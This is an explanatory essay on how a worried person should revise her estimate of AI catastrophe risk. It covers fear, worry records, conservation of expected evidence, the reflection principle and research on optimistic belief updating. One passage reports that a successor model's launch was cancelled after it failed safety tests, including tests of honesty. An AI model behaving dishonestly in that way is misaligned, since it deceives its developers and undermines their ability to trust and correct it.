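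Fear's effect may also depend on whether people can do anything about the danger. The frightened Americans in Lerner's survey planned precautions, and a high estimate can be useful to someone deciding whether to take them. Participants waiting for a shock could not prevent it, so a comforting belief was their only relief. This explanation is plausible, but Engelmann and colleagues never gave participants any control over the outcome, so their experiments can't confirm it. If it is right, Ruth's fear may have raised her estimate while she thought she could help and lowered it once she felt helpless.

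People also differ in how biased they are. Each participant answered many times, so Engelmann and colleagues could measure individual bias, and a person's bias in one half of the trials correlated at about 0.5 with their bias in the other half. Most people leaned towards the harmless pattern, but some leaned the other way. Those who said they habitually expect the worst tended to show less wishful thinking, although this was clear only after the researchers excluded people who had struggled with the instructions. Participants who reported more anxiety showed, if anything, slightly more wishful thinking. An earlier version of the paper reported no correlation between wishful thinking and worry about climate change.

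Ruth therefore can't infer from her fear alone that her January estimate of 30% was too high. She may have been picturing disaster vividly while also playing down ambiguous evidence because it frightened her. If playing down the evidence had the larger effect, an honest correction would raise her estimate.

### How many worries come true

*Exposing Worry's Deceit* (LaFreniere and Newman, 2020) compared people's worries with what later happened, which is a direct test of whether worriers overestimate risk. For ten days, twenty-nine people with generalised anxiety disorder recorded their worries when prompted, and they tracked the outcomes over thirty days. Overall, 91.4% of their predictions did not come true, and the most common result for an individual was that none did.

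We can tell that the patients overestimated their risks because the chances they gave were, on average, much higher than the rate at which the worries came true. The 91% figure alone wouldn't show this, since patients who gave each worry a 9% chance would have been almost exactly right. The study had only 29 participants, all in treatment for worry, so it doesn't show how people without the disorder would have done.

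Hirsch and colleagues use similar records in therapy. They cite a figure of 85% for the share of worries that turn out better than expected, and say the share very often exceeds 95% among their own patients. They suggest their share may be higher because they ask patients to write down a concrete feared outcome, such as a named manager saying their work is poor, rather than just "performance review". A concrete outcome is easier to check, and it is also less likely than a vague one, so some of the difference may come from the wording.

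It is a coincidence that 8.6%, the share of worries that came true, is close to Ruth's 10%. The study covered worries that could come true within a month, and most everyday worries are about things that have happened many times to many people. We have no comparable record of what happened to civilisations that built powerful AI.

An exercise from the same therapy shows why such a record matters. The patient estimates the probability of a feared outcome, thinks of ways the situation could turn out well, spends two minutes vividly imagining one of them, and then estimates the probability again. Imagining an event tends to make people expect it more, so the second estimate will probably be lower whether or not the worry was justified. For everyday worries this does no harm and usually makes the estimate more accurate, because the patient's record already shows that most of them end well. If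 Ruth spends an evening picturing a future in which AI cures diseases and stays under control, her estimate may well fall for the same reason, but she has no record from which to judge whether it should.

### Calmer without being more accurate

Treatment reduces distress. Of the 57 patients in the service that Hirsch and colleagues describe, 74% met the criterion for recovery from anxiety and 53% met the stricter one for worry. These criteria measure how people feel and function. Researchers have done less work on whether patients' predictions also improve.

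*How Do Patients' Fear Prediction and Fear Experience Impact Exposure-Based Therapy* (Hilleke, Lang and colleagues, 2025) followed 268 patients with panic disorder and agoraphobia as they repeatedly entered situations they feared, such as buses and supermarkets. Before each exercise the patients predicted how afraid they would be, from 0 to 10, and afterwards reported how afraid they had been. On the first bus ride they expected 7.7 on average and experienced 5.8. Over repeated exercises, expected fear fell by about 1.4 points and experienced fear by about 1.3, so the gap hardly changed. Patients whose expected fear fell furthest tended to improve most, but improvement was not reliably linked to their predictions becoming more accurate. Earlier studies found mixed results on whether such predictions become more accurate.

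The patients were predicting their own fear. As they grew calmer, the bus became less frightening, so they were right to lower their predictions. Calming down might lower Ruth's estimate too, but it would not change the risk of an AI catastrophe.

Predictions of catastrophe would be a closer comparison. Hilleke and colleagues describe a study by Pittig and others of beliefs such as the expectation that a panic attack will cause a fatal heart attack. Patients whose beliefs changed more tended to do better in therapy. Calm and accuracy go together here because the belief is false and a therapist can tell the patient so with some confidence, but no therapist can tell Ruth what the right doom estimate is.

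### How much can "I was anxious" justify?

Fear can account for the whole of Ruth's drop only if it multiplied her January odds by 3.9. That is not far below the factor of 4.9 that separated people terrified of flying from people who hardly minded it, and part of that difference may have come from beliefs that caused the fear. Ruth would be claiming that fear distorted her judgment of AI nearly as much as a severe phobia distorts people's judgment of planes. That isn't absurd if she was having panic attacks, but it is hard to believe if she was only uneasy and sleeping badly.

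She should also allow for the possibility that fear lowered her estimate by leading to denial. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that fear doubled her odds, a 35% chance that it made no difference, and a 15% chance that denial halved them. Her corrected January estimate would be 18%, 30% or 46% in those three cases, and weighting each figure by its chance gives about 26%. Even if she were certain that fear had doubled her odds, her estimate would fall only to 18%.

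These weights are guesses, and others are defensible. But without more evidence about her own case, "I was anxious" seems to justify taking a few percentage points off 30%, not twenty. If fear had made a takeover story feel likely, and a rebuttal then persuaded her that it was less likely than it felt, the rebuttal has already corrected that error, and she shouldn't lower her estimate for it again.

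Evidence about Ruth's own case would have to come from records made at the time, because now that she is calm, she may easily remember herself in January as more irrational than she was. *Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2005), a follow-up to the terrorism survey, tracked how Americans' judgments changed over the following year. Medical News Today (2005) reported that Fischhoff advised judging past decisions from historical records rather than memory.

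Suppose she had noted her estimate and her mood every few days, during a period when she read nothing new about AI. If she averaged 30% on bad days and 24% on good ones, her mood was shifting her odds by a factor of about 1.4, much less than 3.9. She still wouldn't know which figure was better, since she might have been exaggerating the risk on bad days or denying it on good ones.

To settle that, she needs predictions she can check against outcomes. She could write down specific fears about AI that will come true or fail within a few months, such as a serious accident or the collapse of a safety agreement, and record how likely she thinks each one is and how frightened she feels. If her probabilities on bad days averaged 40% and only two in twenty of those fears came true, while her probabilities on good days were about right, she would have a reason to trust her calm judgment over her frightened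 one, though a weaker reason for extinction than for next month's news. The reason would also be weaker if she had marked the outcomes herself, so she should ask someone else to do it, as LaFreniere and Newman did with their patients' records, which independent raters coded.

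## Can a reassurance you expect in advance be sound?

Suppose that in January, when she was still at 30%, Ruth told Sam that she expected to be at 10% by spring, and she was right. People can often predict which way good evidence will move them, though Sam might find her prediction suspicious, since someone who knows where her opinion is heading could adopt it now. Probability theory limits how sure Ruth could have been that she would end up reassured, and the limit depends on how worried she would have become otherwise.

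### Today's credence is an average of tomorrow's

Let H be the claim that AI causes a catastrophe, and E a piece of evidence that Ruth might find. If H is true, she either finds E or doesn't, so:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

Write P(H|E) for the probability of H given that she finds E. By definition, P(H and E) equals P(H|E) × P(E), and the same goes for "not E", which gives:

P(H) = P(H|E)P(E) + P(H|not E)P(not E)

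The left side is Ruth's credence before she looks. The right side contains the two credences she might hold afterwards, each multiplied by her chance of ending up with it.

Ruth's search for a persuasive rebuttal had a 90% chance of succeeding if no catastrophe is coming and a 60% chance if one is. Her overall chance of finding one was 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 81%, and finding it lowered her estimate of catastrophe from 30% to 22%. If she had found nothing persuasive, she should have raised her estimate to 63%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible estimates average to her original 30% (0.81 × 0.222 + 0.19 × 0.632 = 0.30). Ruth could therefore be 81% sure that her search would reassure her, provided she was ready to more than double her estimate if it failed.

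Yudkowsky named the rule in the essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) and concluded that nobody can devise a plan for gathering evidence that will, on average, raise their confidence in a claim. The rule is an instance of the law of total expectation, which the Alignment Forum's reference page *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives as another name for it. The mathematics is older than the essay, and by the 1930s probabilists were studying martingales, quantities whose expected next value always equals their present value. Philosophers discuss the closely related reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984.

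If an observation counts in favour of a claim, its absence has to count against it. Yudkowsky illustrates a violation of this rule with witch trials. Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned women, complained in 1631 that judges took both a wicked life and a virtuous life as proof of guilt, on the grounds that witches pretend to be virtuous.

### Expecting to go down is allowed

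A rational person can sometimes predict the direction of their next update, though people sometimes misremember the rule as forbidding this. Yudkowsky's essay doesn't make this mistake, but *Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) quotes a later Facebook post in which he describes a sane person's opinions as "a random epistemic walk". Joe Carlsmith corrected the error with an election example in a 2023 essay about AI risk. Someone is 99% sure that Trump won and is about to open a newspaper that will settle it. They should be 99% sure that their credence is about to rise to 100%. They can't adopt the higher figure in advance, because there is also a 1% chance that it will fall to zero, so their expected credence is still 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99.

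The same is true of less conclusive evidence. Lewis imagines a forecaster in January 2022 who gives Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election. The next piece of news might raise this to 63% or lower it to 54%. For the possible estimates to average 60%, good news must be twice as likely as bad. This is reasonable, since someone who thinks Macron will probably win should also think the next piece of news will probably favour him. A long run of small steps in one direction is therefore poor evidence of irrationality, and Lewis points out that forecasters' estimates often move this way.

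Ruth puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30%, so she thinks AI probably won't cause one. In many situations, she should therefore expect to become less worried as she learns more. So far, her prediction to Sam is what we would expect from someone at 30%.

Time alone can also lower an estimate when the question has a deadline. If an event could happen at any moment before some date, each day that passes without it slightly reduces the chance that it will happen in time. But this effect is far too small to help Ruth. Suppose her 30% estimate covers the next fifty years and she spreads the risk evenly across them. Three months without a catastrophe should lower it to 29.9%.

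The passage of time can also be a reason to worry more. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"*, a forum post, describes someone who believes that AI will destroy humanity unless researchers find a way to make it safe first. Each month without a solution should make this person a little more worried, and a convincing solution would make them much less worried. The post's title refers to the advice that anyone who notices a trend in their own opinions should jump to the end of it. This person would be wrong to follow that advice, because they would be ignoring the chance that researchers find a solution.

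### When worry should rise before it falls

Carlsmith's essay includes a case, suggested by the researcher Katja Grace, in which even a person who expects to be safe should expect to become more worried first. Suppose you are in a boat on a river. You think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and if there isn't one, a sign a mile ahead will say so. If there is a waterfall, you give it a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you. Your chance of dying is now 8%. In a mile you will probably see no sign, which will raise it to 10%. Then, most likely, the waterfall will turn out to be small and you will stop worrying.

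Someone who expects powerful AI to arrive, and probably to turn out well, is in a similar position. Each advance makes it less likely that the technology will stall, while evidence that it is safe may come only later. Such a person might coherently predict more fear this year and relief in twenty years. But the size of the change still matters. A passenger who sees no sign and whose estimate jumps from 8% to 50% has either learned something else about the waterfall or never believed the 8%.

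Carlsmith came to suspect an error of this kind in his own work. His original estimate, from 2021, was a 5% risk by 2070, and he put the chance that anyone would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a 7.7% risk if such systems exist. His estimates therefore implied that, when faced with machines that outdo people at science, strategy and persuasion, he would on average be about 92% confident that things would be fine. On reflection he expected to be much more frightened than that, so the 5% was too low.

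Ruth can do the same calculation. Her 30% included a 60% chance that someone builds AI capable of a catastrophe. If she still believes that 60%, her new 10% implies that, on seeing such an AI, she would be 83% confident of surviving it. If she expects to be much less confident than that, her estimate has probably fallen too far, unless she also thinks she would be overreacting.

### GPT-6 as a test

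Carlsmith asked readers to make this kind of prediction about a model that did not yet exist. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", whatever that means to you. If it is, you would put doom at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Your estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, which is 42%. Carlsmith worried that people would instead rely on a gut feeling formed before they had seen the model. They might say 20% if it is scary smart and 10% if it isn't, for a total of 18%, and then jump to 50% when a scary smart model arrived. Such a person could predictably lose money. Today they would agree that, if GPT-6 is scary smart, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom. They expect the ticket to be worth $20 at that point, but they will then think it is worth $50.

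OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model qualified as artificial general intelligence, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. Martindale (2026) was less enthusiastic, writing in *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* that benchmarks suggested many of the usual weaknesses alongside the strengths. OpenAI itself warned of challenges with alignment, or getting the model to behave as its makers intend. Later that month, the company cancelled the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*.

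Anyone who accepted Carlsmith's illustrative numbers in 2023, and who finds GPT-6 scary smart, should be at about 50% now, before accounting for anything else they have learned. If they are at 25%, they need to say what reassured them. They could also decide that GPT-6 isn't what they meant by "scary smart". The phrase is vague enough to make this easy, so they should ask whether they would have said the same in 2023.

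Ruth could make the judges' mistake about the cancelled launch. If she is comforted that the tests caught a dishonest model before its release, then a pass should have worried her at least slightly. If she would have taken a pass as a sign that the model was safe, and takes the failure as a sign that the tests work, she had arranged to be reassured either way. She could coherently be reassured by the company's decision to cancel and alarmed by the failure itself, but then she has to decide which matters more.

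### How sure of comfort can anyone be?

Back in January, Ruth was at 30% and expected to fall to 10% or below. Call her chance of doing so q. The most favourable case for a large q is the one in which she falls to exactly 10% when reassurance comes and rises to 100% when it doesn't. The average must still be 30%, so:

0.30 = 0.10q + 1.00(1 − q)

This gives q = 0.7/0.9, or 78%. She can be 78% sure of ending at 10% only if she would be certain of doom in the remaining 22% of cases. If she is 90% sure, her credence in the other 10% of cases would have to be 210% to keep her average at 30%, which is impossible.

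The general version follows in the same way. Let p be the credence now, a the level she hopes to fall to, and c the highest level that bad news could take her to. Then:

q ≤ (c − p) / (c − a)

When c is 1, this becomes (1 − p)/(1 − a). Carlsmith states an equivalent limit for rising credences: nobody should be more than 50% sure that a credence will double, or more than 10% sure that it will grow tenfold. Ruth's credence in safety has to grow from 70% to 90%, a factor of 1.29, so she can be at most 78% (1/1.29) sure that it will. The limit is much tighter for people who are nearly sure of doom. Someone at 95% can be at most 5.6% sure of ever falling to 10%.

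Few people expect the next few months to leave them certain of doom, so Ruth's realistic limits are lower than 78%. The table shows how confident she can be, at most, that her estimate will fall from 30% to each level, depending on how far bad news could raise it.

| Falling from 30% to | If bad news could take her to 100% | If it could take her to 60% | If it could take her to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
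| 20% or below | 88% | 75% | 50% |
| 10% or below | 78% | 60% | 33% |
| 5% or below | 74% | 55% | 29% |
| 1% or below | 71% | 51% | 26% |

The last column probably describes many frightened people. They can easily imagine reading something that calms them down, but they feel they have already heard the worst and can't think of anything that would raise their estimate much. If that is true of Ruth, she can be at most one-third confident that her estimate will fall to 10%. So before trusting an expected reassurance, she should ask what she would believe if it didn't come. If her answer is "about what I believe now", she isn't justified in expecting much reassurance.

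Being sure in advance that you will become more alarmed is a similar mistake. A person who puts AI risk at 10% can be at most 33% sure that the next big AI release will raise their estimate to 30%.

### Choosing only reassuring things to read

Ruth might try to get round these limits by choosing her reading. Suppose an essay picked at random from everything written about AI risk has a 60% chance of being reassuring if no catastrophe is coming and a 40% chance if one is. A reassuring essay found that way favours safety by a ratio of 1.5, and five independent ones would lower her estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 30% to about 5%. But if she picks five essays from a list of reassuring ones, she is certain to read five reassuring essays. If she still scores each at 1.5, her estimate will fall to about 5% whether or not a catastrophe is coming.

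However, she needn't disregard the essays. One-sided arguments can be sound, just as a mathematical proof is valid even if the mathematician never looked for a disproof. Demski (2019), in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*, admits to having once thought that listeners should ignore the arguments of anyone paid to argue for one side. Demski instead advises working out how convincing the case should look, given how someone selected it, and then updating on the difference between that and how convincing it actually looks.

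Suppose Ruth puts the chance that AI will be unsafe at 30%. She thinks clever optimists would have a 95% chance of producing a strong case for safety if AI is going to be safe, and a 90% chance if it isn't. Reading a strong case should then lower her estimate only to 29%. If their best case turns out to be feeble, she should raise it to 46%, even though everything she read was meant to comfort her. This is hard to do, because a feeble essay can still feel reassuring. She also has to guess the 95% and the 90%, and if she made the second figure 50%, she could justify a much larger drop after reading a strong case.

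The correction works only if Ruth knows how her evidence was chosen. *Updating for Externalists*, a philosophy paper, discusses people who can't always know exactly what their evidence is. It recounts Salow's argument that, if such people follow the standard Bayesian rule, they can design experiments guaranteed to raise their credence in any claim they like, true or false. The paper concludes that they should reject the rule, because this is not rational inquiry on any sensible theory. In an everyday version, Ruth might ask Sam to forward her only the hopeful articles. If she later forgets that she asked, she will be surprised by how much good news there has been.

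### Stopping once comfortable

Ruth could read both sides fairly, stop on the first day that she reaches 10%, and otherwise keep reading until the question is settled. Her final credences must still average 30%, so the calculation above applies, and her chance of ever reaching 10% is at most 78%.

Her reason for stopping doesn't make the estimate unsound either, provided she has weighed everything correctly up to that point. If what she has read supports 10%, it does so whether she stopped because she felt better or because the library closed. She has only given up the chance to learn more, which might matter a good deal if she has decisions to make.

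Stopping does more damage when her estimate contains errors. Suppose the evidence supports 30% throughout, but each week her mood makes her say 20%, 30% or 40%, with equal chances. If she decides to stop the first time she says 20%, she has a 96% chance of stopping within eight weeks, although she has learned nothing. If those changes had been honest updates that could never take her above 40%, she could have been at most 50% sure of ever reaching 20%. To guard against this, she could decide in advance how much to read, or average her weekly estimates instead of keeping the last.

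### How much should an estimate move about?

A diary of estimates contains some evidence of such errors. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) starts from the idea that people who change their minds a lot should, on average, be learning a lot. It measures movement as the sum of the squared changes in credence, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the credence. Uncertainty is therefore largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

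The proof takes one line of algebra. If a credence goes from p to r, the movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is:

(r − p)² − [p(1 − p) − r(1 − r)] = (2p − 1)(p − r)

Conservation of expected evidence makes p − r average zero, whatever p is, so the whole expression averages zero too. Augenblick and Rabin illustrate the result with someone who watches two coin tosses and wonders whether both will land heads. Her credence starts at 25%, and her uncertainty is 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, she drops to zero, with movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, she rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, with total movement of 5/16. Each happens half the time, so the average movement is 3/16, equal to her initial uncertainty.

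Suppose Ruth's path from 30% to 10% was less direct than it seemed, and her diary reads as follows.

| Entry | Change | Change squared | Uncertainty, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | | | 0.2100 |
| 15% | −0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.1275 |
| 35% | +0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.2275 |
| 10% | −0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0900 |
| 30% | +0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.2100 |
| 10% | −0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.0900 |

Her movement adds up to 0.205, about 70% more than the 0.12 drop in her uncertainty would justify. But the two have to match only on average, and an honest reader could easily meet a run of conflicting evidence. One of Augenblick and Rabin's formulas implies that a Bayesian who starts at 30% has at most a 5% chance of total movement above roughly 2.5. They suspect the true cutoff is considerably lower, but at 2.5 Ruth would need about sixty swings of this size before anyone could rule out that she was updating properly. They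 also offer a more sensitive test that pools many diaries, but recommend using it only when the total movement is at least 3, which would take about fifteen diaries like hers.

The test is also poorly suited to catching motivated reassurance. It mainly detects a tendency to drift back towards 50%, and Augenblick and Rabin say other tests are better at detecting a steady drift towards one answer. If Ruth had gone straight from 30% to 10%, her movement would have been 0.04, well below the 0.12 reduction in uncertainty. But too little movement in a single diary proves nothing. Someone who never sees certain evidence can also pass, as long as they respond correctly to the rest. The diary is better at showing whether Ruth reacts too strongly to each thing she reads.

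People commonly revise their beliefs too much. In the 2019 version of their paper, Augenblick and Rabin examined 593,218 estimates by 3,408 volunteer forecasters of world events, and found that the estimates moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. Forecasters who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second. One reason may be the kind of news they were reading. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. An ordinary week's AI news is weak evidence about human extinction, so Ruth should expect to overreact to it, whether it is alarming or reassuring.

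### The argument over one-percent changes

The same mathematics started a dispute on LessWrong about how often a doom estimate should change. In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, Thomas Kwa considers a person who starts at 50% and moves up or down by one percentage point at a time until reaching 0% or 100%. Each step adds 0.0001 of movement and the starting uncertainty is 0.25, so reaching certainty takes 2,500 steps on average. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, the person should make four or five such changes a week. Ruth, starting at 30%, would need an average of 2,100 steps.

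A commenter named Lawrence replied with a different picture, in which doom either never comes or comes without warning, with equal probability at any time in the next ten years. Someone who starts at 50% should lower their estimate by roughly 0.1 points a week, and the expected number of weeks with a change above one point is 0.5, because such a change happens only if doom arrives. Both pictures satisfy conservation of expected evidence, but they differ on whether the truth about AI emerges gradually or all at once.

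The two later agreed in a joint statement that small, frequent changes are consistent with rationality under reasonable assumptions, and that Lawrence's no-warning model almost never fits a sufficiently smart observer. But they advised against aiming for a one-point change every week, because it is better to think about the problem than to count updates. Kwa's view gets some support from a four-year forecasting tournament on geopolitical questions, in which the most accurate forecasters made frequent, small revisions. However, those questions were answered soon enough for people to learn from their errors, unlike the question of doom.

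Another reader noticed their estimate moving by five points every one to three weeks. Each step of that size uses up 0.0025, so a person at 50% should expect only about 100 of them in all, or fewer than one a month over ten years. The reader concluded that they were updating too much and attributed most of the swings to logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows.

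### Arguments that bring no new observations

Ruth's rebuttals raise the same difficulty. They gave her no new facts about the world, only points she might have worked out for herself. An ideal Bayesian already knows every consequence of its beliefs, so no argument could change its mind. Because people don't know every consequence of their beliefs, conservation of expected evidence might seem not to apply to arguments at all.

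Conservation of expected evidence can still apply to what Ruth expects of her own thinking. She doesn't know which arguments she will read, but she can assign a probability to reading one that convinces her, and ask what her estimate would be if she didn't. If she expects an afternoon's thought to lower her estimate on average, she has a reason to lower it before she starts. A commenter on *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* makes the related point that radical probabilism, a theory that lets credences change without a Bayesian update on new evidence, still keeps conservation of expected evidence. But Ruth loses a firm way to calculate how far a particular argument should move her.

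Ruth may also have counted the same evidence twice without noticing. Another commenter on the same post describes hearing several people announce, one after another, that they have adopted a belief. If the same evidence persuaded them all, a listener who updates on each announcement will go too far, and should move back toward their earlier view instead of following the trend. Ruth could have become too frightened this way if five friends had all read the same book, or too calm if they had all read the same rebuttal.

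Carlsmith thinks people should accept corrections like this without trying to look consistent. He couldn't say whether new evidence had justified doubling his own 5% estimate, and thought it might be best to admit that he had been wrong. So a drop that breaks the limits doesn't show which number is wrong. If Ruth was 90% sure in January that she would reach 10% by April, her April estimate may be wishful thinking, or her January estimate of the risk may already have been too high given what she expected.

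### A wiser future self, or a numbed one

So far Ruth has trusted her future opinions. The reflection principle makes that trust explicit. If she learned today that she would later hold a credence of 10%, she should hold 10% now:

P(H | my later credence in H is x) = x

In one well-known counterexample, someone who eats spaghetti tonight is certain of it, but knows that in a year she will have forgotten and will think it fairly unlikely. She shouldn't doubt it now for that reason. In another, guards make sure that everyone who enters the city of Shangri-La remembers coming through the mountains, including those who came by sea. A traveller who took the mountain path is sure of it on the way, but once inside she can no longer trust her memory, even though nothing surprising has happened. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks how such a traveller should plan to change her credence at the gate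 if she could choose and cared only about accuracy. Presumably she would choose to stay confident, because she is right.

Carlsmith's example is closer to Ruth's case. A person with a flying phobia knows that once on the plane they will think a crash much more likely, but they shouldn't raise their estimate today for that reason. With AI, Carlsmith generally trusts his future self more, since that self will have more evidence and direct experience of the machines, but he calls this a judgment call. He also notes that people get used to things quickly. Someone may meet the AI they once dreaded and feel little because their surroundings are so familiar. He would still take a calmer future self seriously, since the earlier fear may have been excessive.

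Suppose that in January Ruth thought she was equally likely to be wiser or merely numb by April. A wiser Ruth would have a 60% chance of saying 10% and a 40% chance of saying 60%, which averages 30%. A numb Ruth would say 10% whatever the truth. The total chance that she says 10% is therefore 80%, above the 78% limit. Her January beliefs are still coherent, because she thinks there is a 50% chance that her April opinion won't reflect evidence. But if someone told her in January that she would say 10% in April, she should lower her estimate only to 22.5%.

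In April, Ruth can't easily tell whether she has become wiser or numb, since either way she feels calm and her estimate is 10%. She can make it easier to tell by writing down in January what frightens her and why. If she has become wiser, she should be able to answer those arguments, but if she is numb, she may find only that they no longer bother her.

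## Does good news move the estimate as far as bad news of equal weight?

Suppose Ruth keeps reading about AI after April, with her estimate at 10%. An alarming item and a comforting item of equal strength should move her estimate equally far in opposite directions. If the comforting items regularly move it further, her estimate will fall even when the news as a whole is balanced.

As with Ruth's drop from 30%, the two moves have to change the odds by the same factor, not the probability by the same number of percentage points. Her 10% is odds of 1 to 9. An alarming item with a likelihood ratio of 2 doubles them to 2 to 9, a probability of 18.2%. A comforting item of the same strength halves them to 1 to 18, or 5.3%. The rise of 8.2 points and the fall of 4.7 are both correct. If she reads both items, in either order, she returns to 10%.

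A person at 10% who always moves five points, whether the news is good or bad, leans towards comfort, because going up to 15% multiplies the odds by 1.6 while going down to 5% divides them by 2.1. A person at 90% with the same habit leans towards alarm.

Even a modest bias adds up over many items. Suppose Ruth had read seven alarming and seven comforting items when she was at 30%, each with a ratio of 1.5, and had given the alarming ones half their proper weight. Half the weight means a factor of 1.22, because two such factors multiply to 1.5. She would have ended at about 9%, although the fourteen items together supported no change.

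### Good and bad news about one's own risks

The best-known evidence that good news moves people's estimates further than bad news comes from *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality* (Sharot, Korn and Dolan, 2011). Nineteen people had their brains scanned while they estimated their chances of suffering each of 80 misfortunes, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. After each estimate they saw the average chance for someone in similar circumstances, and in a second session they estimated again. In the paper's example, someone who guesses 40% for cancer and learns that the average is 30% drops to 31%, while someone who guesses 10% and learns the same average rises only to 14%.

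Fifteen of the nineteen participants revised their estimates more after good news than after bad. The link between the size of the surprise and the size of the revision was more than twice as strong for good news (0.72 against 0.33). Participants remembered the good and bad figures equally well, so they had not simply forgotten the bad ones.

Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016) replied in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* that the pattern is a statistical artefact, which unbiased people could produce. Suppose a man with good locks thinks his odds of being burgled are 0.6 times the average person's. He believes the average chance is 46%, so he puts his own at 34%. When he learns that the average is 30%, he lowers his estimate to 20%. His neighbour has the same locks but believes the average is 17%, so he puts his own chance at 11%. On learning the true average, he raises his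 estimate to 20%.

The first man moved 14 points on good news, and the second moved only 9 on bad news. The first man's estimate was also much closer to the 30% he was shown, which makes his revision look even more eager. Yet the news halved the first man's odds and doubled the second's, as it should have. When Shah and colleagues compared real people with this kind of Bayesian standard, they found no evidence of optimistic updating in five experiments. They added that nobody yet had a robust test for optimistic updating.

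In *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, Garrett and Sharot (2017) accepted that the artefact is possible but denied that it explains the results. The artefact depends on people thinking themselves safer than average. People who think themselves average adopt the figure they are shown, so they revise by the full difference between it and their earlier estimate, whether the news is good or bad. In Garrett and Sharot's earlier data, people put their own odds at a mean of 1.12 times the average person's, compared with 0.70 for the people in Shah's simulation.

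Garrett and Sharot also ran a new study, in which 142 people estimated their chances of various everyday events in the coming month. For unpleasant events, they moved their estimates 10.66 points after good news and 6.62 after bad. For pleasant events, the figures were 8.71 and 7.79. Good news about a pleasant event means a higher number, so if people were merely quicker to revise numbers downwards, they should have moved further after bad news about these events.

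Shah and colleagues had found such a reversal. Garrett and Sharot blame Shah's lists of events. Most of the events were rare, which left more room to revise down than up. When Garrett and Sharot simulated people who answered at random using those lists, the same reversal appeared every time. Marks and Baines (2017), in *Optimistic belief updating despite inclusion of positive life events*, note that bad news about pleasant events had also surprised Shah's participants more than good news, by 13.6 points against 7.3. They reran the experiment on 51 people with half the events and more evenly matched surprises, and found optimistic updating again.

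Researchers then studied how people revise beliefs about events that nobody much cares about. If the revisions are lopsided there too, people's wishes can't be the reason. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, reported that they are, in three experiments with 300 people, although the results varied with the sample and the method of analysis. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, asked 100 people about things like buying laundry detergent and found no lopsidedness. They also reanalysed Burton's data, including a fourth experiment. Three of the four analyses they tabulated showed the effect only in the first experiment. But when they pooled all 500 participants, those three fell just short of the usual threshold for significance and the fourth passed it easily, so the title is stronger than their results justify.

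Other reanalyses also disagree. In *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, participants moved further on good news, although simulated Bayesians given the same information moved further on bad news. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* found that pessimistic updating was more common than optimistic updating, and that a sizeable fraction of people were largely rational. In *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?*, healthy people moved 12.49 points on good news about unpleasant events and 7.98 points on bad news, but for pleasant events they moved 7.82 points on both. People with depression showed no reliable difference between good and bad news.

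People's tendency to update more on good news than on bad news about personal misfortunes has persisted after several attempts to correct for artefacts, so it is probably real for many people. But its measured size depends too much on the method for Ruth to use it as a correction.

Results on feedback about oneself are just as mixed. *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias* describes an experiment by Eil and Rao in which people revised their opinions of their own intelligence and looks more readily when the feedback was flattering than when it wasn't. Möbius and co-authors likewise found that people departed further from Bayes' rule after bad news about themselves. But a later review by the economist Michael Thaler lists three such experiments that found people updating more on good news and five that did not. The wish to think well of oneself can easily affect beliefs about AI risk too,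 because someone who has publicly predicted disaster gets good news about their own judgment whenever a model misbehaves.

### Reading the news while frightened

Ruth was frightened in January and calm in April, and fear may change how people weigh news. In *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat* (Garrett, González-Garzón and colleagues, 2018), nineteen people expected to give a speech on a surprise topic in front of a camera and a panel of judges, while sixteen others expected to write a short essay that nobody would judge. Both groups then did the task with misfortunes and averages. The calm group favoured good news, but the threatened group did not, because it responded more to bad news than the calm group did and about as much to good news. Among 28 firefighters who did the task on shift in Colorado, the more anxious ones also gave bad news more weight.

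In the electric shock experiments described earlier, threat made people more wishful. Those participants were judging the thing that threatened them, whereas a speech is unrelated to burglary or card fraud. Ruth was afraid of AI and was reading about AI, so the shock experiments are the closer match to her case.

Khalid, Morlaas and colleagues (2025) found in *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* that the lean toward good news also disappeared among people in France during the pandemic, and had returned by June 2022. This time it disappeared because people tested during the pandemic took in less of the good news than those tested before or after. Their response to bad news did not reliably change.

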